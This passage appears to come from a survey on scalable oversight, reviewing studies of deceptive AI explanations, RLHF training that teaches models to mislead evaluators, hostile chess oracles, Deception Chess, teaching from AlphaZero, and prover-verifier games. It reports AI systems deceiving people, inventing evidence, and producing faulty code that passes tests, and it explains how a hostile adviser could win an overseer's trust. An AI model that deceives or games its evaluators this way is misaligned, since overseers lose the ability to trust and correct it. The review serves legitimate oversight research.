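#### Explanations meant to mislead

The AI's errors in these experiments were unintended. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberate deception. In the study, 589 people rated statements, such as news headlines, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. Some saw only "this is true" or "this is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. The verdict was sometimes deliberately wrong, and GPT-3's reason then supported the wrong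 verdict.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no more resistant. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more likely than others to believe a false headline about it after reading a deceptive explanation.

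Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This may be because someone who already believes a true headline can move much further away from it than towards it, so the result does not necessarily show that lies make better arguments. The researchers had also selected high-quality explanations, and the participants were all US citizens fluent in English (MIT Media Lab, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation*, 2025). Still, the experiment shows that even GPT-3, a model from 2020, could make a wrong verdict more convincing by giving reasons for it.

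Readers found deceptive explanations of false headlines less convincing when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons given, though the researchers found no reliable difference for true headlines. But a deceiver can make the logic valid and put the falsehood in a premise. Danry and colleagues imagine an AI that blames vaccine production for the climate crisis and names two real manufacturing processes as the source of the emissions. If those processes did release enough greenhouse gas, the conclusion might follow. To spot the error, a reader has to know how much they actually release, and the explanation gives her no way to find out.

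#### Training for approval

Training can make a system more misleading without anyone intending it, because developers commonly reward language models for answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers that look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a QuALITY question, or its solution to a programming problem, was correct. Similar people judged the model's work from before and after the training.

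The training made the model's work more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the story questions and by 18 on the programs. On the stories, the model learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. Some of its faulty programs passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. An overseer who judged the model by how often she approved its work would have concluded that it was improving.

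A protocol may therefore work well in a trial with a fixed model and get worse once developers start training on the overseer's verdicts.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

Some explanations help people reject wrong advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked 731 people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the AI explained its suggestion by highlighting a path to the exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake. The researchers measured *over-reliance*, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

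The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a 50-by-50 grid. People could solve a small maze almost as quickly as they could check the path, but in a large one, following the path saved them most of the work.

The researchers then gave other participants the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". The list contained as much information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace every step themselves, and they over-relied on the AI about as much as those who got no explanation. In the version that was easiest to check, the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but the software had marked the error for them. A real system cannot mark a mistake it has not detected, and a deceptive one would have no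 reason to.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by costs and benefits. People check advice when checking seems worth the effort. A simplified calculation shows what this implies for better systems. Suppose a participant earns a bonus *b* for each right answer, and the AI is right with probability *p*. If she follows it blindly, she earns *pb* on average. If she checks, and checking catches and corrects every error, she earns *b* minus the cost of her effort, *c*. Checking therefore pays only if

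c < (1 − p) × b

In one experiment, the researchers paid each person a bonus of 50 cents per correct maze in one half of the session and 1 cent in the other. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, checking is worth at most 10 cents for the larger bonus and 0.2 cents for the smaller one. People did accept fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. If the AI were right 99% of the time, checking would be worth at most half a cent even with the larger bonus. As systems improve, an overseer has less reason to check any one answer, unless checking becomes easier at the same rate or the rare errors are very harmful.

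*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. On this view, it matters little whether an explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. An explanation may correctly identify the word "crisp" as the reason an AI classified a beer review as positive, but a person still has to read the review to know whether the classification is right. A highlighted path through a maze lets a person check the answer even if the AI found the path by a different method.

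Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In all five cases where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 cases, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when the AI gave only its answer and confidence, so the explanation may have contributed nothing. However, Fok and Weld classified the results themselves and could see how each experiment had turned out. They also regard verifiability as a matter of degree, which leaves room for judgement in the sorting.

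The experiments described above mostly fit the claim. In 2022, participants could look up a quotation in the story in seconds, and the story questions were the ones where they did better than they could have by combining their own knowledge with the assistant's. The highlighted words in Bansal's reviews showed people what had influenced the AI but not whether it was right. In Recchia's second experiment, people could use the whole web to check, but the legal and medical explanations did not make checking quick or simple enough for a layperson to finish in 20 minutes.

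The best predictor of whether an explanation improves decisions is therefore how much easier it makes checking the answer than working it out. Clarity, length and the reader's sense of having understood are poor predictors. The check must also be able to expose a wrong answer. If a proposed path through a maze crosses a wall, the reader can see that it is wrong, but a fluent paragraph of legal reasoning may read equally well whether its answer is right or wrong.

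An overseer may check an explanation correctly and still not know whether to accept the answer. If the highlighted path crosses a wall, the participant knows that this path fails, but another path might still lead to the same exit. If a patient finds a mistake in the case for surgery, surgery may still be the right choice. A genuine quotation from a story can also mislead if a later passage contradicts it.

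How easy a check is also depends on who does it. Anyone who can see the walls of a maze can check a path through it, but checking an argument about hearsay requires noticing when it leaves out an exception. Lawyers, who need the advice least, are the people best able to notice this.

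## Can a weak chess player use a much stronger adviser?

Researchers can use chess ratings to measure how much stronger an adviser is than the player it advises, which they can rarely do in law or medicine. Chess programs, known as engines, play far better than any human and can grade every move after the game. In most positions the grade is only a very good estimate, but databases record perfect play for all endgames with at most six pieces. A researcher can therefore give a player an adviser of almost any strength and find out afterwards which advice was good, even if the player could not tell.

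### Following an honest adviser

In the simplest case, the adviser is honest and the player always follows its advice. Keren (2026) studied this case in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* to find out how much a cheat gains from using an engine only a few times per game. Two copies of the engine Stockfish, weakened to a rating of 1500, played each other. A full-strength copy, rated 3190, could replace a few of White's moves with its own. By the Elo formula, a 1500-rated player could expect to score about one point in 17,000 games against the full-strength copy.

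Keren compared three ways of choosing when the helper steps in. The helper could pick moments at random, wait until its own move would improve White's expected result by more than a set threshold, or compare the gain from stepping in now with the gain it could expect from waiting. The table gives White's average score in percent.

| Moves replaced (at most) | Random moments | Threshold | Looking ahead |
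|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| 1 | 51.2 | 65.6 | 70.5 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 76.2 | 82.2 |
| 3 | 55.3 | 83.8 | not tested |
| 4 | 57.0 | 90.7 | not tested |

One well-timed move from the helper added about 140 rating points, while one at a random moment added nothing and five at random moments raised the score only to 58.5%. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from the helper knowing when help was needed. A person who consults an adviser only when she feels unsure has to find those moments herself, and some of the most dangerous positions may look safe to her.

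White also played the helper's moves without evaluating them, so the scores measure the benefit of deferring to an honest adviser. People would probably gain less, because they have to play the rest of the game alone. From positions at move 30 where White's expected score was 75%, the weakened engines went on to score 81%, while humans with about the same Lichess rating scored 64%. Keren suggests subtracting about 8 points from the results to allow for this, which would leave a human with 63% after one well-timed move.

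### Moves a weaker player can follow up

People who copy an engine's move often reach a position they can't handle, so a strong move can be wasted on them. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) tried to build engines that avoid this problem. They wanted a much weaker player to be able to take over at any moment and still do well.

Their main test was a tag-team game. Each side had a strong engine and a weak one, and a coin flip before every move decided which one played it. The partners could not consult each other. The weak partner was always a version of Maia trained to imitate human players rated about 1100 on Lichess, near the bottom fifth of players there. The opposing side's strong partner was Leela, an open-source engine that played at about 3050 in these tests.

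Hamade and colleagues made one of their engines by training Leela further on 10,000 tag-team games, so that it learned to allow for Maia's interventions. The retrained engine scored only 12.5% against the original Leela in ordinary chess, but 55% when each had Maia as a partner. By the Elo formula, it was about 340 points weaker on its own and about 35 points stronger as a partner.

A second engine did better without any training. Before each move, it worked out who might play the next two moves, used a model of Maia to predict the weak players' choices, and picked the move with the best average result. Against Leela, it scored 14% in ordinary chess (about 315 Elo points worse) and 66.5% in the tag-team game (about 120 points better). When a second copy of Maia replaced the strong engine, the team scored 7.5%, so being weaker and more like their partner does not by itself explain these engines'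 success.

The second engine's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, each lowering its team's winning probability by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its partner's moves lowered it by 3.37 points each, compared with 4.21 for the moves of Leela's partner. Some of that difference came from traps. The engine was choosing both moves that its own Maia could follow up and moves that the other team's Maia would answer badly. A version that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that only helped its partner scored 57%. The retrained engine showed no immediate helping effect. It succeeded through small traps and by steering the game, over many moves, into positions that suited its side.

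The benefit also depended on knowing the partner. The second engine's score fell from 66.5% to 53% when both teams' weak players were Maias imitating players rated 1900. It fell to 44% with a weakened version of Stockfish that was about as strong as the original Maia but played in a very different style, so Leela was the better partner in that case. The results were more encouraging with models of 23 individual human players, where the engine had a median score of 53.3% using only a general model of players at a similar level.

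Hamade and colleagues offer a way to measure whether a strong player's choices make sense to a weaker one. They count a move as intelligible if the weaker player can find an effective way to continue after it. This measure is useful because many good chess moves have no short explanation. However, they did not test their engines with human partners, the engines gave no explanations, and the weak player never had to decide whether to accept a move.

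The traps are a warning for oversight, though. An engine that can predict a weak player's mistakes can use that knowledge to protect her or to exploit her, and exploiting her was easier in the tag-team game.

### An adviser that may want the player to lose

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed an experiment in which a chess player is advised by an *oracle*, an AI that can act on the world only by exchanging messages. At the start of a game, she receives either a friendly oracle, whose goal is for her to win, or a hostile one, whose goal is for her to lose. Both play far better than she does. She knows the probability of getting each kind, but not which one she has.

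At first, the player (called the advisee), her opponent and the two oracles would all be AIs. They would learn their strategies over millions of games, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. The opponent would train separately so it could not adapt to the oracles. The advisee would choose a move before seeing the advice, then keep her move or switch to a suggested one. This would show how often the advice changed her decision. People could take the advisee's place once the oracles were ready.

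#### When blind trust pays

Sometimes a player should follow advice that she cannot evaluate, even when it probably comes from an enemy. Suppose that her chance of winning is *w* if she ignores the oracle, *f* if she obeys a friendly one and *h* if she obeys a hostile one. If the oracle is friendly with probability *q*, obeying pays on average when

q × f + (1 − q) × h > w, or equivalently q > (w − h) / (f − h)

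Miller and colleagues give the example of a prize hidden behind one of N doors. The oracle knows which door, and the player may open only one. A guess succeeds with probability 1/N, a friendly oracle always names the right door, and a hostile one never does. The player should therefore obey if the probability that the oracle is friendly exceeds (1/N − 0) / (1 − 0), or 1/N. With 100 doors, the player should obey an oracle that is 98% likely to be hostile, because obeying gives a 2% chance of finding the prize, compared with 1% for a guess.

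Suppose, for illustration, that a chess player in an even game would win 50% of the time alone (*w*), 98% with a friendly oracle's help (*f*) and 2% with a hostile oracle's help (*h*). Blindly obeying the oracle improves her chances only if it is more likely than not to be friendly. In a nearly hopeless position, where she would win 2% of the time alone, 50% with friendly help and never with hostile help, the threshold drops to 4%, because hostile advice can lower her chance of winning by only two percentage points.

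A player who obeys for this reason is not overseeing anything, so the experiment has to exclude such cases. Miller and colleagues would make hostile oracles common enough that always obeying does worse than always ignoring the advice. They would also track the player's estimate of her chance of winning, to see whether she changes her move only when she is desperate. If she still benefits from the advice overall, she must be telling some good advice from bad. The key measurement is the probability of friendliness below which she ignores all advice. A threshold of 40% would be worse for oversight than one of 20%.

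#### Why good advice must also look good

A hostile adviser that suggests an obvious blunder reveals that it is hostile. It has to lead the player into positions where a bad move looks attractive and fails only several moves later. If it first gives good advice to win her trust, it may leave her so far ahead that she can win without its help.

The best move can look absurd to a human player, and a hostile oracle could defend a bad move with the same words a friendly oracle would use to defend the best one. The friendly oracle may therefore have to suggest a weaker move whose merits the player can see, which leaves some of its extra ability unused, however honest it is. Whether a move looks good depends on how people see the board, so both oracles would need to understand the player as well as the game.

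Miller and colleagues hoped someone else would build the oracles. They also suggested giving the player friendly and hostile advisers at the same time, most of them hostile, and letting them argue.

### The Deception Chess games

In 2023 members of the online forum LessWrong tried something close to this last version, with people as the advisers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. The player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900, and his three advisers were rated up to about 1600. One adviser was honest and two were trying to make him lose. They discussed the moves in a group chat for about two and a half hours. The opponent was a computer program whose rating Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300, so without advisers Alex could have expected to score only about 9% against it.

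Alex won. Afterwards he was 70% confident that the honest adviser was Aphyer, who was one of the liars. The honest one was Zane.

Alex had concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers. The advisers suggested many moves that he could recognise as good but would not have considered himself, and he found judging a move much easier than finding one. Scalable oversight depends on the hope that judging is easier, and at this gap in ability that seems to have held for many of the moves. But the liars had also given him a lot of good advice. One of them, Aphyer, planned to build trust and betray Alex later, but the opponent played so badly that the game ended before the betrayal began.

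Alex's trust in an adviser was a poor sign of that adviser's honesty. At move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, supported an aggressive queen move. Aphyer, the dishonest one, also thought it was the best move, and so invented a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex chose a quieter move and trusted Aphyer more. When they checked the game with an engine, they found that Black really could have trapped the queen, so Zane had been wrong and Aphyer's lie had accidentally saved Alex from a possible disaster.

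At move 30, Zane suggested pushing a pawn to reach a simpler and, Zane believed, winning endgame. The push looked like a sacrifice, so nobody trusted it. Zane later wondered whether it would have been better to avoid suggesting suspicious-looking moves, even correct ones. This is the friendly oracle's problem, and it arose with an adviser only a few hundred rating points stronger than the player.

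#### The second game

The player in the second game, Max, was new to chess. His advisers, again one honest and two lying, were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. His opponent was a program with an official rating of 1400, which was probably too high. Max lost. At move 22, one of the liars, Blake, told him to take a rook with his knight. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder. Max was afraid of running out of time and took the rook at once, and White captured his queen on the next move.

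Afterwards Max said he was sure that Blake had been lying, although he may have decided this only after the blunder. He had not realised that there were two liars, but once he knew, he identified the other with 90% confidence. So Max lost although he identified both liars correctly, at least in hindsight, while the winner had trusted a liar. The result in these games depended on choosing good moves, which is a different skill from knowing whom to trust.

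The blunder did not need a deep explanation, because the opponent could punish it on the next move, and a beginner with time to look at the board could have seen that. In other positions, the advisers found that they could not usefully discuss more than one or two moves ahead with Max. They relied on general principles instead, which made it harder for the honest adviser to show why his suggestions were better.

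Max had also misunderstood chess notation more than once and played moves his advisers had not intended. The write-up treated these mistakes and the lack of time as confounders. One commenter disagreed, arguing that people who rely on AI advice will also be confused, rushed and prone to simple errors, so preventing those errors is part of the adviser's job. Another replied that a beginner who keeps mixing up the notation would lose even if all three advisers were honest, and that nobody would give a hard programming task to a grandmother who had never written code. The first answered that people today may understand the alignment of superhuman AI about as well as the grandmother understands programming.

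Both have a point, and a control game in which beginners have three honest advisers could separate the two problems. If the beginners still lose because of notation, the result is evidence about communication across a large gap in ability, but not about deception. If they win, the dishonest advisers caused the earlier losses.

#### Questioning the advisers

Time pressure was less of a problem in *AI debate* (Willis, 2023), which asked readers of the same forum to choose one move in a given position. Willis wrote the parts of two AI advisers, at least one of them deceptive, and readers could question both.

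One reader, rated about 1450 on Chess.com, questioned both advisers at length and bluffed by pretending to trust neither. The reader ended up 75% confident in the liar and chose its move. An engine put White about two pawns ahead after the honest adviser's move and about two pawns behind after the liar's. The liar's move was a blunder because it allowed a capture by Black. The reader had accepted the liar's claim that this capture would not work, and never asked the honest adviser about it. After following the engine's analysis for six moves, the reader still could not see why Black was winning.

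Another reader, rated about 1400, had leaned towards the honest adviser, mainly because the liar had ignored one of the opponent's possible replies. Looking for such omissions is a reasonable test for someone who can't follow the analysis, but it does not always identify the liar. In another of Willis's positions, a player rated 2100 noticed that both advisers had left out an obvious reply, and then chose the slightly weaker move.

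Willis concluded that advisers could not settle a disagreement by arguing about exact sequences of moves, because there are too many possible continuations. They could argue from general principles instead, but a liar can do that just as well, and the right move depends on the exact sequences. The advisers in the second Deception Chess game had faced the same problem.

All this evidence is thin. Zane organised only two games, and Willis's test drew a handful of readers. The gaps in ability were also small by the standards of chess engines. Alex's advisers were perhaps 600 to 800 points above him, while the best engines are more than 2,000 points above a player of his level. The organiser did not want the advisers to use engines, because they would have passed on moves without understanding the reasons for them.

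One commenter outlined a more systematic experiment, which would leave out deception at first. A player would measure her rating with help from one engine, then from stronger and stronger ones. Next she would get advice from two engines of different strength without knowing which was which. If she could tell them apart, her rating should be close to the one she had with the better engine. Repeating the test with engines rated 1800 and 2100, and then 2700 and 3300, would show whether there is a level above which she can only guess. The experiment would measure the performance loss at several gaps in ability, which neither of the two games could do.

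### Settling the argument on the board

Chess may also make the overseer's job too easy. If two advisers disagree about a move, they can play the game out from that position while the player watches. Another commenter proposed doing this on every turn, with the player copying whichever adviser won more often. A dishonest adviser could then win only by playing good moves, so the player would get good moves either way. She would not need to understand any explanation, because she could judge the advisers by the results of their games.

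This works best when the advisers are about equally strong. A much stronger dishonest adviser could recommend a weak move and still win from the resulting position, so the player would learn which adviser was stronger rather than which move was better.

The organiser wanted to forbid such trial games, because nobody can try out a plan for controlling advanced AI at a safe distance before relying on it. But the commenter pointed out that the ban would be hard to enforce. If one adviser names a reply that refutes a move and the other counters it, they are already playing the game out in conversation. The commenter suggested limiting each adviser to one recommendation and perhaps one answer to a question from the player. The organiser agreed that this might help, as might a shorter time limit.

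Real decisions differ in how far they allow this kind of test. A programmer can run a proposed change on a copy of the software and undo it if it fails, although a hidden flaw might not show up. A patient choosing between surgery and drugs cannot undo the operation if it turns out badly. Her specialists can tell her what happened to other patients, but she has to rely on their explanation of why her case is similar.

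## Can a stronger system teach its overseer what it knows?

*Teaching* here means explanation that raises the overseer's own ability and so narrows the capability gap. When a specialist explains why surgery suits a particular patient, a medical student who is listening may learn enough to judge the next case herself, while the patient gets help with one decision and will need the specialist again for a different illness. Researchers test for teaching by giving the overseer new cases without the system's help.

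An explanation can improve an overseer's decisions without teaching her anything. Hamade and colleagues designed chess engines to suit a weaker partner. The engines raised the team's score, but the partner played no better afterwards. If a system did teach its overseer, she could judge more of its later advice herself, even when it gave no reasons. The gap in ability would still widen if the system improved faster than she did.

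### What AlphaZero has in common with human players

Teaching is easier when the pupil already has words for what the teacher knows. AlphaZero trained only on its own games, so its ideas might have had no human counterparts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for such counterparts inside its neural network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). Each layer turns a chess position into a long list of numbers, called *activations*. The researchers took human concepts that ordinary chess programs can compute, such as king safety and piece mobility, and tried to predict each one from a weighted sum of the activations.

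This worked for many concepts. The activations often predicted them better than the raw position did, so the network had computed something close to the human idea. But the match was usually incomplete, and the method shows only a correlation, so a network may contain information about king safety without using it to choose a move.

The part that human concepts do not explain is hard to interpret, because it could be knowledge that people lack or a familiar idea stored in a form that a weighted sum misses. Some of AlphaZero's strength comes from searching through far more continuations than a person can. A pupil cannot learn to do that, but may be able to learn ideas that the search uncovered.

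### Lessons for four grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas missing from human play and teach them to some of the world's best players. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's activations. If *z* is the list of activations for a position and *v* is the direction, the product v · z (matching entries multiplied, then added up) measures how strongly the concept is present.

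Nobody could label examples of an unknown concept, so the researchers relied on AlphaZero's preferences. From a given position, its search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. They looked for a direction *v*, with most of its entries zero, such that

v · z(preferred line, move t) ≥ v · z(inferior line, move t) for every move t

They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, rated different moves as best, so the concepts were likely to be ones the program had learned late in its training.

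The same inequality determined which positions were used for teaching. A position served as an example of a concept if the concept's direction separated AlphaZero's preferred line from an inferior one at every move. The examples of a concept therefore shared a plan in the network's representation, even if no person could name it.

Schut and colleagues then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught and whether it was new. For the first test, the pupil was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the second test, they compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. They kept a concept only if activation patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns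 from the human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 in every 1,000 of the original candidates. A concept that passed was probably rare in human games, but some players may still have known it.

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study. Each player first tried four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores do not identify the players.

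| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better there because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and would be lost if the pawn had not moved. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen were both familiar ideas, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the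 concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a similar puzzle afterwards. The 2023 version suggests that people may find this concept hard to learn because they give more weight to material and king safety.

#### How much did the lessons teach?

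Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The last two players improved by only two puzzles and one puzzle, which could easily be chance. The study had no control group, so it can't rule out that the grandmasters learned only to look for strange moves, though the researchers think experienced players are less susceptible to this. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The researchers did run this kind of comparison with their computer pupils, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

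The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the final test they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

All four were near the top of human chess, and Schut and colleagues chose them because they suspected only such experts could learn the new concepts. A beginner would probably get little from a list of moves without explanation. Scalable oversight has to work for people whose ability is much further below the system's than these four players' was.

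The study marked players' answers against AlphaZero's moves, so a player who simply learned to think more like AlphaZero would score higher even where AlphaZero was wrong. This hardly matters in chess, where AlphaZero is so much stronger than the players. It matters more in oversight, because an overseer has to catch the system's errors, and lessons from that system could teach her to make the same ones.

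### Did superhuman programs make Go players better?

The board game Go provides far more data. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Superhuman programs became publicly available the following year, and professionals began to study with them. Players are not allowed to use the programs during matches, so any improvement in their match play reflects their own ability.

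*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to grade 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. A move's grade depended on how much it lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's best move. The quality of moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found that the average move lowered a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points before the first such program became public. Afterwards, that loss shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30%. Players of all skill levels improved, and the less skilled gained more.

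Memorising the programs' moves is unlikely to explain all of the players' improvement. To test this, Shin and colleagues left out the roughly 40% of human moves that matched the program's first choice, and the rest still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also showed it, by which point almost every game has reached a position that no earlier game contained. A player could still have remembered one of the program's other good moves.

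Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier, and with better results. Before 2016, the first new move in a game was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves, and afterwards it was about 0.1 points worse.

#### What caused the improvement?

A comparison of moves before and after 2016 cannot rule out other changes in how professionals trained, and Shin and colleagues do not settle the chain of causes. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This suggests that the programs contributed to the improvement, although military service may also have left the soldiers less time to practice.

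Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players. After March 2016 the players could study AlphaGo's moves but not the calculations behind them, and their play hardly improved. Their play improved greatly only after October 2017, when public programs let them see the estimated chance of winning after any move and the replies the program expected. The researchers conclude that people learn more from a program's reasoning than from its actions alone. But the programs also let players check their own games as often as they liked, so the gain may have come from unlimited practice with feedback.

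Most of the gap also remained after the improvement. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, notes that no human player has reached a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. If the two ratings are comparable, even a player rated 3,900 could expect to win only about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

### A controlled test with a simpler lesson

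In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) assigned people to groups at random, so they could test cause and effect directly. The 1,155 participants chose ten moves through a network whose links gained or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400. People tended to avoid the losses, but a small learning program found the strategy within five minutes.

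The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were copies of the program. Everyone in the later generations was human. These players could see the average scores of some players from the previous generation, choose one to learn from, copy that player's solutions and then try new networks alone.

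In nine of the 15 populations that started with programs, the strategy survived in every later generation. The other six learned it but later lost it. Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, only one discovered it. Between 30% and 50% of people in the later generations of the mixed populations described the strategy in their own words, although they had seen only demonstrations.

A machine can therefore teach people a general rule that they would rarely find on their own. But this rule fits in one sentence, and the learners could tell from the scores whom to copy. In pilot experiments, strategies that required long and exact sequences of moves were too complex for people to learn and pass on.

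### When the explainer has not found the rule

The programs in these studies could already do what they were teaching. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied AI agents that had to write explanations while they were still working out the rules. This is common because an agent on a long task often replaces its history with a short summary, and another agent may continue from that summary.

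Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one world, an agent faces two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and must discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. Each attempt, or "life", earns up to five marks. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one life each and received only a note of at most 300 characters from the previous agent. Every life began from a different situation, so a note was useful only if it described something generally true.

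All six language models did worse in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of what the single agent had gained from its experience. For four of the models, a chain of eight agents performed about as well as the single agent had after four lives.

Liu then varied what the agents could see. The table gives the average marks of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in lives five to eight, in the ten worlds where it lost most.

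| What the agent had at the start of each life | Marks out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Its own memory of all earlier lives | 4.24 |
| The full record of other agents' lives | 4.29 |
| A short note written from the full record | 3.47 |
| A short note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |

Handing over to a new agent did not lower the score, and compressing the record once lowered it by 0.82 marks. Writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82 marks, or 70% of the total loss. This repeated rewriting accounted for 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which lost about as much from a single compression.

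The agents' notes left rules out mainly because their writers had not yet worked them out, not because of the length limit. The designer's note stated all of a world's rules in 300 characters or fewer, and with it the six models averaged between 4.61 and 4.99 marks. For the two strongest models, a fact that was correct in one note was still correct in the next almost 90% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only about 15% of the time. A rule that took several lives to discover was especially easy to lose, because each writer dropped observations that did not yet seem important. Asking for evidence, or for a list of what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference.

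An overseer could face the same problem with a system that performs well but cannot state the rule behind its success. If she asks for a clearer explanation, she may get one that is better worded but still omits the rule. Access to the original record would help, as would examples like the ones the grandmasters studied, because she could look for the pattern herself. But Liu's agents handed over to copies of the same model, and a weaker overseer might not find the rule even with the full record.

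When someone has found the rule and can state it briefly, a weak reader can do almost as well as a strong one. After learning from their own experience, GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.57 marks and the much weaker GPT-6 Luna averaged 2.13. With the designer's note they averaged 4.99 and 4.62, so the gap shrank from 2.44 marks to 0.37. But Liu had kept only worlds in which a weak model could succeed with such a note. AlphaZero's reasons for getting the opponent to move a pawn to h6 many moves before a queen sacrifice may not fit into 300 characters, or into any explanation a beginner could use.

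## What does it cost to make a strong system's work checkable?

Liu's agents left rules out of their notes mainly because they had not yet found them. A system may also solve a problem reliably but write a solution that nobody can check. This can easily happen by accident, because developers often reward a model only for its final answer, not for clear work. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a strong model for solutions that a much weaker model could judge correctly. People also found these solutions easier to check, but the strong model got fewer answers right than it could have.

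### The prover-verifier game

In a *prover-verifier game*, a strong model called the *prover* writes solutions and a weaker one, the *verifier*, scores how likely they are to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues used school arithmetic problems with known answers. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier had used only about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Each round of the game has two phases:

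1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect.
2. They train the prover against that verifier. For each problem, the prompt assigns the prover a role at random. In the *helpful* role, it earns most for a correct solution that the verifier scores highly. In the *sneaky* role, it earns most for an incorrect solution that the verifier scores highly.

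The verifier's training examples then include the solutions that fooled it, and the next round starts with fresh copies of both models. A trick that worked in one round should fail in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find a new one.

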